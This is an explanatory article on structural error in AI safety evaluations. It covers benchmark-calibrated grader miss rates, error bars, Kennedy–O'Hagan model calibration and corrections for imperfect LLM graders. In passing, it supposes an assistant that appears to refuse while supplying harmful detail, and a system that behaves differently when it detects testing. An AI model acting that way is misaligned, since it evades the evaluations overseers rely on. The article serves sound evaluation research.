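# Structural Error in AI Safety Evaluations Calibrated to a Narrow Set of Benchmarks

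## What a safety evaluation infers from benchmark scores

A safety evaluation is a procedure for judging whether an AI system is likely to cause harm. The system may be a chatbot built on a large language model, or an agent that browses the web and runs programs. Evaluators mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They score the system on these benchmarks and infer from the results how it will behave once people use it.

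Evaluators need assumptions to get from the score to that conclusion. Some are numbers, such as how often the grading program makes a mistake. Others are about how quantities are related, such as the assumption that the grading program makes mistakes equally often on every AI system. Assumptions of this second kind can be wrong even when every number is as accurate as the data allow. This is called structural error, and the usual error bars don't reflect it.

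### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a company wants to release a chat assistant, and evaluators have to decide whether it refuses harmful requests reliably enough. They take 500 harmful requests from two public benchmarks. Of these, 300 ask plainly for help with a crime, and 200 put the same sort of request in a story or a role-play. The evaluators send each request once, and a second language model labels every response as safe or unsafe. It labels 3 responses to the plain requests and 7 responses to the disguised ones as unsafe, so the combined rate is 2%. The evaluators had set a limit of 5% beforehand, so the assistant passes. They conclude that people who ask it for harmful help will get that help less than 5% of the time.

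| Step | A number the evaluators choose or estimate | What they assume about form |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Share of disguised requests: 40% | Harmful requests come in these two kinds, each as a single message |
| Responses | Chance of an unsafe answer to a given prompt | That chance stays the same whatever came earlier in the conversation |
| Grades | Share of unsafe responses that the grading program misses: 10% | It misses the same share for every AI system |
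| Combined score | Weights of the two benchmarks: 0.6 and 0.4 | Fewer failures on one benchmark make up for more on the other |
| Threshold | Limit: 5% | A score of 5% means the same amount of danger for every AI system |
| Claim about use | Harmful requests per 1,000 conversations | The assistant behaves in use as it does under test |

For the row on grading, suppose the evaluators checked the grading program on older assistants and found that it missed 10% of unsafe responses and never flagged a safe one. Correcting for the misses raises the rate from 2% to about 2.2%, still well under the limit. But the new assistant, unlike the older ones, opens with a warning, declines politely, and then supplies the harmful detail anyway. If the grading program misses 70% of responses like that, the 10 it flagged imply a total of about 33 unsafe responses. The true rate is then 6.7%, and the assistant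 should have failed. Checking another 10,000 responses from the older assistants would make the 10% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the verdict.

Grader leniency can vary by this much. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), more detailed instructions made graders 28.9 percentage points less lenient on a classification task, and changing the grader shifted leniency by up to 56.1 points, although accuracy rarely changed much.

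The middle column of the table lists *parameters*, the numbers in an evaluation that evaluators estimate from data or choose. The right column describes *structure*, meaning which quantities the evaluation contains, how they combine, and what it holds constant. Together, these form the *measurement model*, the often unstated assumptions that link test results to the quantity evaluators want to know. Some measurement models also contain a *latent trait*, an unobserved property, such as strictness in refusing, that evaluators infer from many responses.

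*Calibration* here means using benchmark results to fit or choose the parameters, not the accuracy of stated probabilities. The *calibration set* is the collection of tasks, AI systems and labelled responses used in the fitting. *Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the values of the parameters, given that the structure is right. *Structural error*, which some authors call structural discrepancy, is the error that remains even with the best parameter values because the structure is wrong. In the example, no single miss rate is right for both the older assistants and the new one, so better estimation cannot remove the error.

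A *grader* is the program, language model or person that labels the responses, often called a "judge" in papers. A *safety evaluation suite* is a set of benchmarks with its graders, its way of combining scores and its rule for drawing a safety claim. To test whether a suite's structure is wrong, evaluators need cases from outside the calibration set. They can run a *held-out test*, which keeps some tasks, benchmarks or AI systems out of calibration and checks predictions on those. They can also create a *planted case* by deliberately giving an AI system a known fault, then check whether the suite detects it.

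### What an error bar covers

The evaluators could put an error bar on their 2%, usually based on the standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual scores and n is the number of prompts. Here the standard error is 0.63 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 3.2%. This interval indicates only how far the 2% would probably move if the evaluators drew another 500 prompts from the same source and used the same grader. With 50,000 prompts, the interval would shrink to between 1.9% and 2.1%. The evaluators would be more confident in their estimate, but the true rate of 6.7% would still lie outside the interval.

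Even this error bar is uncommon. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Reported error bars often leave out variation that the evaluators could have measured. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three graders score 141 responses from four AI systems to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between graders over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the grading prompt on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. Across his safety and political-ideology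 applications, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

Adding prompts makes the problem worse, because it shrinks the error bar without shrinking the variation between graders. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers, Messing found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew. His remedy is to average over several graders and include the differences between them in the interval. This works when the graders err in different directions. If they share a blind spot, they will agree, and the corrected interval will also be short. Messing acknowledges that outside data is needed to determine whether the graders are correct and whether the benchmark covers the right things.

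An error bar also has to refer to a particular set of questions, and evaluators often don't say which. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, separates two quantities that people tend to conflate. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a system does on the benchmark's fixed questions, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those.

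Suppose a benchmark has n questions and the system attempts each one K times. Let W be the average variance between repeated attempts at the same question, and let B be the variance between questions in the system's chance of success. An estimate of benchmark accuracy has variance W/(nK), because the questions are fixed and only the attempts vary. An estimate of generalized accuracy has variance B/n + W/(nK), because the benchmark could have contained other questions. More attempts per question reduce W/(nK) but not B/n, which falls only with more questions.

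Keller and colleagues estimate both quantities, and for generalized accuracy they recommend a *generalized linear mixed model*. Its simplest form is a regression that models the log-odds of a correct answer as the system's ability minus the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution. They applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report* (2026), gives the main results.

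On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracy figures but different intervals. Intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, as the algebra implies. Some pairs of language models differed significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a new system beats an old one on the benchmark but lack good evidence that it would do so on fresh questions of the same kind.

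The fitted difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had supplied. The systems averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but these averages don't show how the results differed. On word problems about simple tables, the systems were fairly consistent on each question, and some questions were much harder than others. On logical fallacies, the systems were less consistent on each question, and the questions varied less in difficulty.

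The mixed model gave the shortest intervals for generalized accuracy because it assumed more. NIST attaches the condition that the model be "well specified", and notes that the model also provides some ways to check its assumptions. *HiBayES*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes evaluation software that takes such checking further. The software accounts for the nesting of evaluation data (attempts within questions, questions within domains) and lets evaluators compare several statistical models by how well they fit. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, results clustered near "always solved" and "never solved", and a model that allowed for this extra variation fitted better than the plain binomial. Evaluators can therefore catch some structural errors with benchmark data alone, but they cannot catch an error this way if all the candidate models share it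 or if it shows up only on another kind of data.

Generalized accuracy has this limit because it covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. Its wider interval allows for other questions from the same population. If the requests people make in use come from a different population, where the system's failure rate is higher by some amount D, the estimate is off by D. The variance does not include D, so adding more questions from the benchmark's population does not reduce this error.

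In the invented evaluation, the evaluators could correct for some shifts by reweighting the two benchmarks. If 90% of real harmful requests were disguised, compared with 40% in the test, the reweighted estimate would be about 3.3%. But reweighting can't account for users who work towards a harmful request over ten messages, because neither benchmark contains a conversation.

Even the population that the existing questions were drawn from is usually poorly defined. A random sample would at least give the interval a definite meaning, but Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the papers they reviewed used random sampling, alone or with other methods. In one of their examples, a benchmark takes mathematics questions from an exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language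 models struggle.

### How suites come to rest on few benchmarks

Evaluators can come to rely on a narrow set of benchmarks through sensible habits, without anyone deciding to. Written guidance is recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which calls for comments on a draft guide by the end of March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since issued advice on behalf of nine countries and the European Union in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The advice mainly covers capability tests, but safety evaluators face the same choices.

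The Network tells evaluators to start by surveying public benchmarks, to avoid those that are too easy or too hard for comparing systems, and to consider whether others have already reported results on a benchmark. This advice is reasonable, but it ties a suite to past systems. A prompt that every earlier assistant refused is useless for ranking those assistants, so evaluators have a reason to drop it, even though a new assistant with different training might comply with it.

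Tuning makes an evaluation more dependent on the systems used to develop it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that scoring rubrics for open-ended answers may need refinement on early outputs, and that evaluators should document each change and validate automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample. These are good precautions, but a rubric refined on three systems will still suit those three systems, and a threshold that separates last year's acceptable assistants from the unacceptable ones will look well placed on the same data. The Network excludes the interpretation of results from its advice, so it gives no guidance on how to get from a score to a claim.

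The benchmarks also overlap. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of the 59 from 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from older datasets, up from 10 of 43 in 2023. The review also looked at 29 releases of leading language models in mid-2024 and found that developers had reported results on only 14 open safety datasets, 6 of which appeared just once. These counts are two years old and leave out private tests, which 11 of the 16 releases with any safety results had used. Reuse is common outside safety too: 42.6% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed took data from existing benchmarks. Agreement between two benchmarks that share prompts should count for less than it seems to, because they are not independent evidence.

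Benchmarks that share no prompts may still share a structure, which is probably the more serious problem. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, coded 210 safety benchmarks by hand. They found that 81% test only for risks their designers defined in advance, 79% reduce safety to a pass or a fail, and 68% use isolated exchanges of one message and one reply. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish degrees of severity, so most would count a mild insult and a usable weapon recipe as one failure each. Only 2 look for unforeseen risks. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative, but the proportions are lopsided enough that a fair amount of miscoding would not change the overall pattern.

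Evaluators often add benchmarks to make a suite more trustworthy. The extra data narrow the parameter estimates, but whether they reduce structural error depends on which benchmarks the evaluators add. Six single-turn benchmarks may give an assistant similar scores, and a seventh may match them, yet all seven may provide no evidence about how the assistant behaves in the tenth message of a conversation.

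Most benchmarks also stay the same while conditions around them change. Yu and colleagues found that 89% use fixed data. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026 about how they maintain their work. One updates his benchmark regularly and estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes, because public prompts soon end up in the training data of language models. The other four had not updated theirs and had no plans to. They mentioned cost and lack of incentive, and one said he had never learned whether anyone was using his benchmark.

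Five people recruited from the researchers' own networks and social media cannot represent a field. Even so, the participants working in industry said that they do not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. They rely on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), user logs and user feedback, and they constantly revise these internal tests. Such evaluations may well avoid some of the narrowness of the public benchmarks, but Li and colleagues point out that companies rarely share them, so outsiders have little chance to check.

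## Why fitting can hide an error of structure

Engineers and climate scientists dealt with structural error long before AI evaluators did, because they rely on simulators, programs that compute how a physical system should behave. A simulator usually has parameters that nobody can measure directly, so its users fit them to observations, but sometimes no values fit. *Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models* (Plumlee, 2017) gives the example of a falling ball. If a simulator ignores air resistance, no choice of starting speed and acceleration due to gravity will reproduce the path of a ball that the air slows down.

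The statistical methods developed for such cases also apply to a measurement model, since it too predicts observations from parameters. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, complains that applied mathematicians had tools for propagating uncertainty about a simulator's inputs to its output but ignored uncertainty about its structure. Error bars on benchmark scores leave out structural uncertainty in much the same way.

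### Splitting reality into simulator and discrepancy

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed the equation that most later work starts from:

observation = simulator(x, θ) + discrepancy(x) + noise

Here x stands for the conditions of the measurement, which the experimenter knows, and θ for the unknown parameters. The discrepancy is the gap between simulator and reality that remains even when θ is right. It depends on x, so it doesn't average out, whereas the noise does. (The full version also multiplies the simulator's output by an unknown constant, which later authors often leave out.)

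Without the discrepancy term, fitting θ is ordinary regression, and any systematic gap gets pushed into θ. With the term, the equation has a different problem. Write the simulator as η(x, θ) and the discrepancy as δ(x), and suppose that some pair θ and δ reproduces reality exactly. Now pick any other parameter value θ′ and define a new discrepancy:

δ′(x) = δ(x) + η(x, θ) − η(x, θ′)

Adding η(x, θ′) to both sides gives η(x, θ′) + δ′(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x). The two pairs give the same prediction at every x, so even unlimited data could determine only the sum, not how it divides between η and the discrepancy. Statisticians say that θ is *not identifiable*, or that θ and the discrepancy are *confounded*. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, note that current methods have this problem too, because unless something restricts the discrepancy, one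 can always construct one that makes a given θ fit perfectly.

The hypothetical chat assistant is an example of this. The grader flags 2% of its responses, which fits a true unsafe rate of 2.2% if the grader catches 90% of unsafe responses, and 6.7% if it catches 30%. The flagged responses alone can't show which rate is correct, however many there are.

### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied the problem on an example small enough to work by hand. A machine turns effort x into work. In an ideal machine the work would be θx, where θ is the efficiency, and the true efficiency is 0.65. Friction takes a growing share as the effort rises, so the work actually done is

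0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The experimenters don't know about the friction. They fit the straight line θx to readings taken at efforts between 0.2 and 4.

Dividing each reading by its effort gives an implied efficiency. On the true curve, this falls from 0.644 at x = 0.2 to 0.542 at x = 4. Least squares picks the θ with the smallest total squared error, which amounts to averaging the implied efficiencies with weights proportional to x². The high-effort readings, where friction lowers efficiency most, therefore count most. For 31 evenly spaced readings, the average is 0.565. This *best-fitting value* brings the wrong structure as close as possible to the true curve over the range of the data, but it isn't the machine's efficiency.

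Suppose the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the estimate is then 0.015, and if the estimate equals its expected value, the 95% interval runs from about 0.535 to 0.594. The true efficiency of 0.65 is well outside this interval. If the experimenters repeat every reading 100 times, the interval shrinks to between 0.562 and 0.568, so the estimate becomes more precise but no closer to the true efficiency.

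In *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (2015), O'Hagan gives the results of straight-line fits to samples of different sizes over three ranges of effort, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Number of readings | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
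| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

In the first column, the estimate from 31 readings was 0.656, which was almost exactly right, but only by luck. With more readings, the estimate moved away from the truth towards 0.605. The last row also shows that the best-fitting value, and so the best straight line for this machine, depends on the range in which the readings lie.

Inside the range, none of this harms prediction much. At x = 4, the line fitted to the 31 readings predicts 2.26 units of work and the machine does 2.17, so the prediction is about 4% too high. At x = 10, the line predicts 5.65 and the machine does 4.33, so the prediction is 30% too high, and the error is more than six times the noise in a single reading.

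Using the true efficiency would have made the forecast worse. A straight line with θ = 0.65 predicts 6.5 at x = 10, which is 50% too high and less accurate than the prediction from the best-fitting line, whose θ had absorbed some of the effect of friction. A wrong parameter can partly compensate for a wrong structure, which is why the fit looks good. Correcting the parameter without correcting the structure can therefore make predictions worse.

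In O'Hagan's second example, an object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. Its true peak is 12.17 units, at time 2.24. Fitting a simulator with the wrong cooling curve to 91 readings between times 0.1 and 1, he gets a peak of 19.42 at time 5.00, with standard errors of 1.55 and 0.47. When the readings run from 0.4 to 4, which includes the peak, the estimates improve to 11.85 and 2.52. But the estimate of the initial heating rate, whose true value is 10, worsens from 10.57 to 12.77. The wider range of data improved some estimates and worsened another because the simulator had only two parameters with which to fit a curve it couldn't match.

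### What checks inside the calibration set can find

The experimenters could have noticed the friction without any readings beyond x = 4. The usual check is to plot the residuals, the differences between the readings and the fitted line. If the structure is right, the residuals scatter evenly around zero. In the simple machine they should form an arch, because the true curve rises 0.06 above the best-fitting line at around x = 1.5, crosses it near x = 3, and ends 0.09 below it.

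With noise of 0.2, that arch is very hard to see. The last eight readings lie about 0.05 below the line on average, but noise alone moves an average of eight readings by about 0.07. Even if the experimenters know the noise level, a general test of fit with a 5% false alarm rate will raise an alarm in only about 8% of experiments like this one. If they suspect curvature and test for it by adding an x² term, they will detect it about a quarter of the time. To detect it four times in five, they would need roughly 140 readings.

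More data of the same kind can make the misfit easier to find if someone looks for it, but they also narrow the interval around the wrong value. Evaluators who use a larger sample only to report a shorter error bar will express more confidence in the wrong value without finding the misfit.

A *posterior predictive check* is a more general version of the residual plot. The analyst draws plausible parameter values from the fitted distribution, simulates a new data set for each draw, and computes a summary of each simulated set. If the simulations rarely produce a summary like that of the real data, the model's structure may be wrong. The check depends heavily on the choice of summary. An average is usually a poor choice because fitting has already matched it to the data. An evaluator comparing only average success rates would have missed the clustering in the GAIA results. Person-fit statistics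 apply a similar idea to one AI system's pattern of answers.

Another check is to fit the same structure to different parts of the calibration set and compare the parameters. With 91 readings in each range, O'Hagan's estimates of efficiency are 0.611 for low efforts and 0.528 for high ones, a difference of almost four standard errors. But the check can miss an error when there are few readings. With 11, the estimates are 0.549 and 0.533, which are too close to raise suspicion.

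Analysts can also fit rival structures and compare them. This may well show that a straight line is wrong, but it is much less useful for finding the right structure. Suppose the experimenters replace the line with a quadratic. The best fit, about 0.642x − 0.0253x², stays within 0.005 of the true curve between x = 0.2 and x = 4. They would need tens of thousands of readings to tell the two apart. Yet at x = 10 the quadratic predicts 3.89 against a true value of 4.33, and beyond x = 13 it predicts that extra effort reduces the work done. The same difficulty arises for AI systems when several curves fit the relation between task length and success.

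Aggregation can also weaken these checks. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (Yang, Semie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a climate simulator can be too warm in one region and too cold in another and still have a reasonable global average. Comparing more regional quantities reveals structural errors that the average hides. A safety evaluation suite has the same weakness if only its combined score is checked against past results.

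A misfit that analysts detect may be harmless. *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration* (2014) compares a simulator of a fluidized bed, in which gas bubbles through a mass of particles, with measured pressure drops. The discrepancy is statistically significant, but it is about 0.05 kilopascals on a drop of about 0.72, or 7%, and the paper treats it as negligible for practical purposes. Significance depends on the amount of data. A test of fit does not measure how close a prediction is to a decision threshold or how far it extrapolates beyond the data, and whether a misfit matters depends on both.

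### Keeping a discrepancy term and constraining it

Analysts who suspect a structural error they can't repair can include a discrepancy term in the equation and specify in advance what it is likely to look like. Kennedy and O'Hagan represented the discrepancy as a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves that can be set to favour smooth ones. O'Hagan describes adding such a term to the model of the simple machine, centred on zero and with no other information. The interval for the efficiency becomes much wider and no longer tightens around a wrong value as data accumulate, though it still misses 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data are accurate and improve with more readings. Far outside that range, the readings carry no information about the discrepancy, so the prediction returns to the fitted straight line.

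The efficiency estimate improves when the analysts include something they know about friction. O'Hagan required the discrepancy to be zero at zero effort, to start out flat, and to slope downwards at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan report that they recovered the true efficiency only with realistic prior assumptions of this sort. To extrapolate, they would also need good prior knowledge of the discrepancy beyond the calibration data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

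Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, show how much depends on the assumption. They split the total discrepancy into an *intrinsic* part, which remains when θ is right, and a *parametric* part, which comes from using the wrong θ. They prove that, for a single parameter and under a mild further condition, the data can separate the two if the analyst fixes the average of the intrinsic part in advance. They suggest setting that average to zero when nothing better is available. In the simple machine, assuming a zero average over the whole range from 0.2 to 4 gives an efficiency of 0.574, hardly better than least squares. Assuming it only between 0.2 and 1, where friction matters little, gives 0.628. The improvement comes entirely from knowing where the straight line is most trustworthy, and that knowledge didn't come from the readings.

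The 2026 paper by Li and Xiong extends this method to more complicated discrepancies and reports accurate predictions of how mirrors for chip-making machines behave at temperatures far above those in the fitting data. That is encouraging for extrapolation, but the analyst still has to set those averages beforehand.

A confident but mistaken prior can be worse than a vague one because it can produce a narrow interval far from the truth. Wu, Shirvan and Kozlowski (2018) warn of this "fake identifiability" in *Demonstration of the Relationship between Sensitivity and Identifiability for Inverse Uncertainty Quantification*. They also find it somewhat paradoxical to ask for the form of the discrepancy, since anyone who knew what the simulator lacked could have built it in. This objection is fair but a little too strong for the simple machine, where one can know that friction only ever reduces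 output without knowing its formula.

Wu and colleagues prefer to look for measurements that respond differently to the parameters. In a simulator of heat and water flow in a nuclear reactor, with five parameters and four measured outputs, they found that the data could determine a parameter only if that parameter substantially affected at least one of the outputs used. For the chat assistant, the corresponding step is to have people label a sample of the new assistant's responses. Unlike additional automated grades, these labels directly show how many unsafe responses the grader misses.

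Even a well-estimated discrepancy between a model's predictions and the measurements doesn't establish which of the two is wrong. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (Spitieris and Steinsland, 2022) uses almost the same mathematical term for a simulator that lacks some physics and for a sensor that reads wrongly. The analyst has to decide which is at fault, because the term should be included in the prediction if the simulator is wrong but removed if the sensor is. Similarly, when an assistant fails on some prompts more often than its other scores suggest, an evaluator has to decide whether the assistant is less safe on those prompts or the grader is harsher on its style.

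### Leaving out what no parameter value can match

Climate scientists often handle structural error by accepting parameter values whose predictions miss the observations by more than measurement error would explain. Yang and colleagues object that this wider tolerance admits values that make up for the simulator's faults, and the estimates drift towards those values. They propose instead leaving out the observations that the simulator cannot reproduce.

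An analyst takes two noise-free readings from the simple machine, at x = 0.5 and x = 4, and accepts any efficiency θ whose prediction is within 0.02 of each. The first reading allows values from 0.594 to 0.674 and the second from 0.537 to 0.547, so no value satisfies both. If the analyst widens the tolerance to 0.15, values from 0.504 to 0.579 satisfy both, but the true efficiency, 0.65, isn't among them. If the analyst instead keeps the tolerance at 0.02 and drops the reading at x = 4, the remaining range includes the true efficiency.

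The full method builds on *history matching*, which rules out parameter values whose predictions are implausibly far from observations. *Calibration and Sensitivity*, a textbook chapter, describes it as a popular alternative to the Kennedy–O'Hagan approach. Yang and colleagues had 100 runs of an atmosphere simulator with different settings of 34 parameters. Because so few runs can't cover 34 dimensions, they trained *emulators*, fast statistical approximations to the simulator, each using only a few parameters. They searched for settings that matched satellite observations in each latitude band, excluded the variables that the simulator could not match, and combined the constraints that the remaining variables placed on the parameters. Repeating the cycle narrowed the plausible settings considerably. Some of the resulting runs had smaller errors than the simulator's default configuration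 on several measures.

Because an emulator is itself uncertain, Yang and colleagues distinguish two quantities. *Intrinsic structural error* is the mismatch that no parameter setting can remove from the simulator. *Detectable structural error* is the mismatch that remains after allowing for uncertainty in the emulator and the observations. A poor emulator can make an impossible output look attainable, so the method doesn't detect the intrinsic error. When the researchers deliberately overstated the emulators' uncertainty in a controlled experiment, the method could also neglect informative observations.

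The opposite mistake is to see a structural error where none exists. If the observations restrict each of five parameters to 5% of its original range, the acceptable region is about 3 ten-millionths of the original parameter space, and a million random candidates will probably all miss it. The method therefore uses much denser sampling before a fit is ruled out. Biased observations can also look like structural error, which Yang and colleagues consider a particular risk for some cloud measurements.

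An analyst who leaves observations out has to decide which ones to drop, and the data may not be enough to decide. In the two-reading example, the straight line can match either reading alone. An analyst who dropped the one at x = 0.5 would get an efficiency of about 0.54, with a very narrow range around it. Dropping observations can also lose information. Yang and colleagues reply that neighbouring regions with less structural error still constrain the same parameters, because climate varies smoothly from place to place. Benchmarks provide less of this constraint, since prompts have no comparable neighbourhood. In a safety evaluation, the results that don't fit may also be the dangerous ones. Evaluators could reasonably exclude a benchmark when estimating a grader's miss rate, but they would still have to report how the assistant did on it.

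### Reporting several structures

If the data can't distinguish between structures, the evaluators can fit several and report the forecast from each. For the simple machine at x = 10, the straight line gives 5.65 and the quadratic gives 3.89. Reporting both shows readers that the forecast depends mainly on the assumed shape, which the interval around either forecast alone would not show.

Problems arise when analysts try to turn such a spread into a probability. Wu and colleagues describe earlier work by Ling and colleagues, who tried five forms for the discrepancy and averaged the results, giving more weight to the forms that better predicted validation data. Wu and colleagues object that a wrong form can keep substantial weight when validation data are scarce, and that the five candidates leave out simple forms such as linear or quadratic ones. The method also has no principled threshold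 for adequate validation, and it requires a lot of computation when there are many outputs.

The weights also can't show which structure holds outside the data, such as at x = 10, because they reflect how well each structure does inside the range, where the quadratic and the true curve are almost indistinguishable. It therefore seems better to report the spread of forecasts rather than average it away, and to call it a spread over the structures somebody thought of. The truth lies between the two forecasts in this example, but it didn't have to. Three straight-line models with different assumptions about noise would have agreed closely and all been wrong.

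### How far the comparison with simulators carries

The algebra of confounding doesn't depend on physics, so it applies equally to AI evaluations, where a model with the wrong structure still has a best-fitting value. Suppose evaluators calibrate a grader on 1,000 unsafe responses labelled by people. Of these, 900 come from assistants for which the grader's miss rate is 5%, and 100 come from an assistant for which it is 55%. Fitting a single miss rate gives 10%, which is wrong for every assistant. The evaluators could catch this error by breaking the results down by assistant, but they couldn't do so for an assistant that wasn't in the calibration set.

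O'Hagan separates *physical parameters*, which have true values that people want to know, from *tuning parameters*, which exist only to improve the fit. A grader's miss rate on a given assistant resembles the first kind, because people could in principle label every response and count the misses. A latent trait such as strictness in refusing may be closer to the second. If it has no value apart from the measurement model that defines it, evaluators can check only whether it predicts anything, not whether they have estimated it correctly. The documentation of mogp-emulator, a software package for work with simulators, describes a similar "best input" approach. This approach treats a simulator's best setting much like a parameter in a statistical model, and interprets it as a true property of the system only in certain situations.

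Evaluators also have less prior knowledge to draw on. Anyone who understands friction knows the sign of the simple machine's discrepancy and that the discrepancy grows with effort. Evaluators can sometimes guess a direction, for instance that a grader will miss more unsafe responses when they come in a style it hasn't met. But they have no theory for predicting how many more, so the informative priors that worked for the simple machine will be harder to justify. They also may not know when they are extrapolating. The simple machine has only one input, effort, so x = 10 is clearly outside a range that ends at 4. Prompts differ in topic, language, disguise and length of conversation, and there is no agreed way to measure how far a new one is from the calibration set.

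In other respects, evaluators are better placed than climate scientists, who have only one Earth and can't observe the climate of 2100. Evaluators can usually run an AI system on new prompts within hours and have people check the responses. They can also run held-out tests and create planted cases. Addressing confounding requires data of a different kind from the calibration set, and these methods provide it.

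But AI systems change, partly in response to the benchmarks, whereas friction in a machine doesn't depend on whether anyone has published the readings. Developers may train on a public benchmark or adjust a system until it passes, and a system may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Each of these can change the discrepancy after evaluators have estimated it, so a correction that worked on last year's systems may be wrong for the next one, even on the same prompts.

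## Errors in how responses are graded

People can't label every response in a large evaluation, so evaluators have them label a sample, count the grader's mistakes on it, and correct the score. Two error rates describe a grader that chooses between two labels, such as correct and incorrect. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly correct responses that the grader labels correct. *Specificity* is the share of truly incorrect responses that it labels incorrect. (When evaluators count unsafe responses instead, "unsafe" replaces "correct" in both definitions.) *Youden's J* combines the two:

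J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that marks every response as correct has a sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of 0, so its J is 0, the same as random guessing.

### Two ways to correct a pass rate

Let t be an AI system's true accuracy. The grader passes most of the correct responses and, by mistake, some of the incorrect ones, so the observed pass rate p is

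p = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity) = t × J + (1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives

t = (p + specificity − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a pass rate of 0.6 implies a true accuracy of 0.5. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction for AI evaluations and add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the pass rate and in both error rates. They simulated a grader with that sensitivity and specificity, using 1,000 graded responses and 200 human labels. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw pass rate hardly ever did, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

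*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human labels instead. People label a random sample of the system's own responses, and evaluators adjust the average of those labels according to how the grader scored the rest. A refined version, PPI++, uses

estimate = human average + λ × (grader's average on unlabelled responses − grader's average on labelled ones)

Suppose people pass 61% of the sample, while the grader passes 54% of the sample and 53% of the other responses. The sample was apparently slightly easier than the rest, so with a λ of 0.29 the estimate falls from 61% to 60.7%. Evaluators choose λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. The best λ approaches 0 as J does, and the estimate then depends only on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen formula, by contrast, divides by J, so its interval becomes very wide when the grader is poor.

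Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also proved that when there are only two possible labels, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the theoretical minimum variance. Their proof assumes that the responses people label are chosen purely at random.

### What each correction holds constant

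Sensitivity and specificity are parameters, and the structural assumption is that they stay the same on other responses. Lee and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, requiring that the probability of each grade, given the true label, be the same in the calibration and test sets.

If this invariance assumption holds, the two sets can differ in accuracy without biasing the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set with a true accuracy of 0.5 and calibration sets with accuracies from 0.25 to 0.75. Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased throughout, but basic prediction-powered inference (where λ is 1) did not. With the error rates above, the grader overstates accuracy by 0.20 in a calibration set with an accuracy of 0.25 and by 0.10 in the test set. Basic prediction-powered inference subtracts the calibration set's 0.20 from the test set's pass rate of 0.6, which gives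 0.4 instead of 0.5.

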